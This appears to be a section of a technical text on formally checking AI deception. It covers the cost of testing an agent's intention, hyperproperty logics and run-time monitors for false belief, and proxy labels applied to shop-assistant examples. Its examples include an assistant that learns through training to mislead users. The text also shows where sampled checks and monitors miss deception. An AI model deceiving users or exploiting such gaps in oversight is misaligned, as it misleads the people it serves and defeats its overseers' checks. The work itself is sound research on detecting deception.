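A program that guaranteed only the target's decision would therefore find no intention. It would approve "always defend", the deceptive policy, and make it the new reference. Definition 6 avoids this mistake because it allows several guarantees at once. If the payments are separate variables, guaranteeing both the target's decision and the strong signaller's payment for defending raises the value of "always retreat" to 3.0. "No attack" then belongs to a smallest sufficient set, so the signaller intends it. Line 3 therefore has to search through combinations of variables and settings.

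### Counting the cost

With 5 variables and 10 settings, there are 50 pairs of a variable and a setting, and the program can either guarantee each pair or leave it alone. That gives 2^50 candidate sets, or about 1.1 × 10^15. At a billion sets per second, trying them all would take 13 days for one policy and one reference policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, which guarantees a variable in every setting or in none, has only 2^5 = 32 candidates. Ten settings is also a small number, since ten yes-or-no outside factors produce 1,024 settings.

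A program that is given the utilities can avoid most of this work. Both policies are fixed during the comparison, so a guarantee in one setting doesn't affect the others, and expected utility is a sum with one term for each setting. The program can calculate what each of the 32 combinations of variables would add in each of the 10 settings, which takes 320 calculations. It then has to find the combinations of gains that just reach the required total. This step resembles the knapsack problem and can take exponential time in the worst case, but it is fast if the gains are multiples of a fairly coarse unit. The program can also use the graph to rule out any variable that is not on a path from the agent's decision to its utility.

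This shortcut does not work for the behavioural test, because an observer who sees only whether the policy changed has no gains to add up. The observer may have to try each set of guarantees separately, so Ward and colleagues tested only one outcome in their CoinRun example.

Reference policies multiply the computation required. An agent that chooses among 3 actions after each of 10 possible observations has 3^10 = 59,049 policies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give computation as one reason for comparing an action with only a few alternatives.

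The number of propositions an agent could deceive someone about also grows quickly. Three binary variables have 8 possible combinations of values, and a proposition is true in some of these and false in the rest, so there are 2^8 = 256 propositions. Five binary variables allow more than 4 billion. Many of these are near-duplicates. If a user wrongly believes on a Monday that the shop is closed, she will usually also count as believing "the shop is closed or today is Sunday", which is also false, so a single lie counts as several deceptions. A developer would need to choose a short list of propositions that matter, and the check would miss deception about anything else.

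Under Definition 6, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, and deciding actual causation is computationally hard in general. Computer scientists group problems by difficulty into complexity classes. For problems in the class NP, a program can quickly confirm a "yes" answer given the right hint, but nobody knows a method that always solves the hardest of them quickly. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) report that under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, deciding actual causation is among the hardest problems in NP if every variable has two values. If variables can have more values, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder. They also prove that a later revision of the definition puts the problem in a still higher class.

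*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) lowers the complexity again. Under the modified definition, the program has to find other variables to hold at their actual values so that changing the cause changes the outcome, which is a problem in NP. It also has to confirm that no part of the cause is superfluous, which is in co-NP, the class where a hint can confirm a "no" answer. If the suspected cause is a single decision, it has no parts to remove, so only the search remains. These worst-case results are about causation and do not establish how hard Definition 6 is to check. A game with five variables has at most 32 sets of variables to hold fixed, so a program could use actual causation as a quick filter before it tests for intention.

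For larger games, Sahbane and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of the settings, but the check would then be incomplete. In the war game, a sample of 20 settings has a 12% chance of containing no weak signaller, in which case the program could not distinguish "always defend" from honesty. If deception occurs in one run in a thousand, the program needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of detecting at least one case.

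Sampling can also produce false alarms, because line 3 compares averages. Suppose a policy earns 1 more than the reference in half of the settings and 1 less in the other half. Its true advantage is 0, so the agent intends nothing. But if the policy does better in 6 of 10 sampled settings, its average advantage in the sample is 0.2, and the program may find an intention that does not exist.

### Knowledge as a property of many runs

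Specification logics can already express conditions that resemble belief. Epistemic temporal logic adds a knowledge operator to linear temporal logic. An agent knows φ at some point in a trace if φ holds in every trace the agent cannot tell apart from this one, given what it has observed so far. Checking this requires the set of all traces the system can produce, rather than a single trace, and a property of such a set is a *hyperproperty*.

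Clarkson and colleagues designed the logic HyperLTL to express hyperproperties. Its formulas begin with quantifiers over traces, where ∀π means "for every trace π" and ∃π means "for some trace π", and each label has a subscript for the trace it describes. In the shop example, an engineer could require the assistant's answer to be informative:

- ∀π ∀π′. (the answer is the same in π and π′) → (open_π ↔ open_π′)

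The truthful assistant satisfies this rule, but the one that always says "closed" violates it, because the user hears the same answer whether or not the shop is open and so never knows which it is.

Knowledge is not quite what a definition of deception needs, however, because nobody can know something false. The actual run is always among those that the user cannot rule out, so if the shop is open, "closed" cannot be true in all of them. To express a false belief, the engineer has to add the runs that the user expects, such as those of a truthful assistant, and give them the label *expected*. The following rule then forbids the false belief that the shop is closed:

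- ∀π ∃π′. open_π → (expected_π′ ∧ open_π′ ∧ the answer is the same in π and π′)

In words, whenever the shop is open, the assistant must give an answer that the user would expect to hear at least sometimes in that case. "Always closed" breaks the rule, because a truthful assistant never says "closed" about an open shop. Somebody has to supply the expected runs, as with the lists of possible worlds in the logics of belief.

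Each of these two rules compares a pair of traces and can be written in HyperLTL alone. Expressing knowledge in general requires stronger assumptions. Clarkson and colleagues prove that HyperLTL can express everything in epistemic temporal logic if agents have perfect recall, meaning they never forget an observation. That is a generous assumption about a human user. If agents also cannot sense time passing, the system must be able to pause in any state, and a label must record whether it has just paused.

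*Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014) proves that, under the standard semantics, even HyperCTL*, a more expressive relative of HyperLTL, cannot express some statements about knowledge, because it cannot relate an unlimited number of runs at the same moment. The translation does work under an extended semantics, in which a quantifier over traces can also introduce new labels with arbitrary values. Bozzelli and colleagues make the missing statements expressible by adding operators that refer to the past, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) notes that adding quantifiers over propositions is also enough. A logic from *Unifying Asynchronous Logics for Hyperproperties* (2024) covers both agents that can sense time and agents that cannot, but no program can decide every model-checking question for the full logic.

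None of these logics supplies an agent's reasons for acting. In the war game, the original signaller and the one rewarded only for defending produce the same traces, so any HyperLTL formula is true of both or of neither. HyperLTL also has no probabilities, so it cannot compare expected utilities. An engineer could add runs in which an outcome is guaranteed and label them as such. A formula could then state that the agent sometimes acts differently in those runs after the same observations, which covers most of the behavioural test for intention. But this comparison would still depend on a policy oracle to supply the extra runs.

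The memory needed to check a rule depends on its quantifiers. If they are all ∀ or all ∃, as in the rule about informative answers, memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With one switch from ∀ to ∃, as in the rule against false belief, it grows polynomially, and each further switch can add another exponential. The 2014 prototype by Clarkson and colleagues took up to about 10 seconds on systems with at most 10 states and could not handle systems with 1,000. Other tools such as MCK and MCMAS check knowledge in multi-agent systems directly.

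### Monitoring at run time

A monitor watches a running system and does not need a model of it. It can usually discard each trace after checking it against an ordinary rule. To check a hyperproperty, however, it has to keep the traces and compare each new one with them, as Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021) explain in *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*.

Their example is a leak that Bonakdarpour noticed in a website for conference submissions. The site listed two of his papers as pending. For one, the "session" column read "not yet assigned", as it did for a paper that another conference had accepted. For the other, the column was blank, as it was for a rejected paper. So he could work out both decisions before the conference announced them. A monitor that checked one row at a time would have missed the leak, because no single row revealed a decision.

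Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner show that a monitor can check a fixed formula with little working memory if it stores its log as a tree, in which traces share their common beginnings. The memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the log's size, however often the formula's quantifiers alternate.

A final verdict is harder to reach. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for the rule that an agent knows φ whenever φ is true. It reports a violation when φ is false in a run that the agent cannot tell apart from an earlier run in which φ was true. Suppose the assistant says "closed" on Monday, when the shop is closed. Based on the runs so far, the monitor counts the user as knowing that the shop is closed. On Tuesday, the shop is open and the assistant says "closed" again. The monitor then reports a violation, because the user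 cannot tell the two runs apart and so did not know on Monday that the shop was closed.

No later run can undo that violation, so it is final. But the monitor can never confirm that the user knew, because the next run might be another Tuesday. For some formulas, neither a violation nor a confirmation is ever final. Beutner and colleagues prove that monitoring is undecidable in general when runs arrive one after another. It becomes manageable for properties where at least one kind of verdict is final.

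The rule against false belief is easier to monitor than the rule about knowledge if the engineer fixes the expected runs in advance. The monitor can then compare each new run only with those, and its verdict never changes. With a language model, the engineer would also have to decide which conversations count as the same to the user. Conversations rarely match word for word, so a monitor that counted every difference in wording would almost never find two indistinguishable runs.

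### A label that changes during training

Suppose that early in training, an assistant says "closed" when the shop is open and "open" when it is closed. The user trusts it, so she stays in only when the shop is open, and the assistant earns 0.4. The truthful reference policy would earn 0.6. Since the reference does better, Definition 6 implies that the assistant intends nothing, and so it does not deceive her. Training then corrects its answers on closed days. It now always says "closed", earns 1, and deceives her whenever the shop is open.

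On open days, the assistant's answer and the user's response are the same as before, and the label has changed only because the assistant now behaves differently on other days. This makes *deceived* awkward as a training signal. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that a reward depends on what happens at each step, but a penalty for deception would depend on the whole policy. An update could therefore change the penalty for behaviour that stayed the same.

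A penalty can even leave the label without a consistent value. In the war game, suppose the signaller's utility falls by 3 whenever the label applies. If the label applies when the signaller is weak, always defending earns 2.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.6. Honesty earns 2.8, so the signaller intends nothing and the label does not apply. But if the label does not apply, always defending earns 2.9 again, so the signaller has the intention and the label applies. The same contradiction arises for any penalty of at least 1, and 1 is also the smallest penalty that removes the incentive to deceive.

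The shield avoids this contradiction because it calculates intention from the game's original utilities and uses the result only to accept or reject a policy. Training with a penalty could also avoid it if the check's utilities left out the penalty. After deployment, a frozen policy's labels stay the same, but each update requires recalculating them. A log of labels should therefore record which policy, causal model and reference policy the program used.

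### Runs that need a third value

Even with a frozen policy, the trace may not contain enough information to determine the label. Suppose a log of the war game records that the signaller defended and the target did not attack, but not whether the signaller was strong. The policy "always defend" produces this trace whether or not the signaller is strong, but the signaller deceives the target in only one of those cases. The labelling function should then return "undetermined".

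A program can compute the label in every setting that fits the trace and return "true" or "false" only if all the results agree. Otherwise the label is undetermined. The same rule works when the engineer is unsure which causal model or reference policy is right. Some runs are undetermined only until the user shows whether she believes the answer.

Rules can also take the third value. The rule G ¬deceived is false if the label is true at any step, true if the label is false at every step, and undetermined otherwise. To use a standard checker, an engineer can replace the label with two true-or-false labels, *certainly deceived* and *possibly deceived*, much as the intention quotient allows separate labels for evidence in each direction.

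Neither label is satisfactory if the log omits the signaller's type. *Certainly deceived* never applies, so a rule against it would permit every deception. *Possibly deceived* applies to every run, even though nine in ten signallers are strong. If the program is given the frequency of each setting, it can instead report the probability of deception, which is 0.1 here, but recording the signaller's type would be better.

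### Labels that a program can compute today

A program can look up the label *lied* for an agent that stores its beliefs and intentions as data, and it can compute *deceived* exactly for a small game with known utilities. In other systems, developers have to use weaker labels that omit intention. The table applies five of these weaker labels to three shop assistants on a day when the shop is open and the user believes the answer "closed". The three are the informed assistant that always says "closed", the mistaken one that is rewarded for accuracy, and the scripted one.

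| Label | What the program compares | Informed | Mistaken | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Said something false* | The answer and the facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Contradicted its information* | The answer and what the prompt or tools supplied | Yes | No | No |
| *Ignored the facts* | Answers from repeated runs in which only the information supplied changes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Misled the user* | The user's later choice or survey answer and the facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
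| *Misled the user and gained* | The same, with a chosen measure of gain | Yes | No | Only if the developer's gain counts |

The last label is close to the functional definition in the survey *AI Deception*, and its results likewise depend on what counts as a benefit.

To compute *ignored the facts*, a developer must be able to replay a conversation with different opening hours. To compute *misled the user*, the developer must find out what the user believed, which is easy in a simulation but difficult with real people. Computing *contradicted its information* requires a reliable way to compare free text with the agent's sources. Another language model might do this well enough for plain facts such as opening hours.

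Requiring both *contradicted its information* and *misled the user* gives the verdicts most people would give in these three cases, since only the informed assistant meets both. The combination also covers the terse assistant, which Definition 6 does not. It misses the remark that "plenty of shops round here close at noon", because this contradicts none of the assistant's information. It would also wrongly flag an assistant that played a lying shopkeeper at a user's request, if the user forgot about the game and stayed at home.
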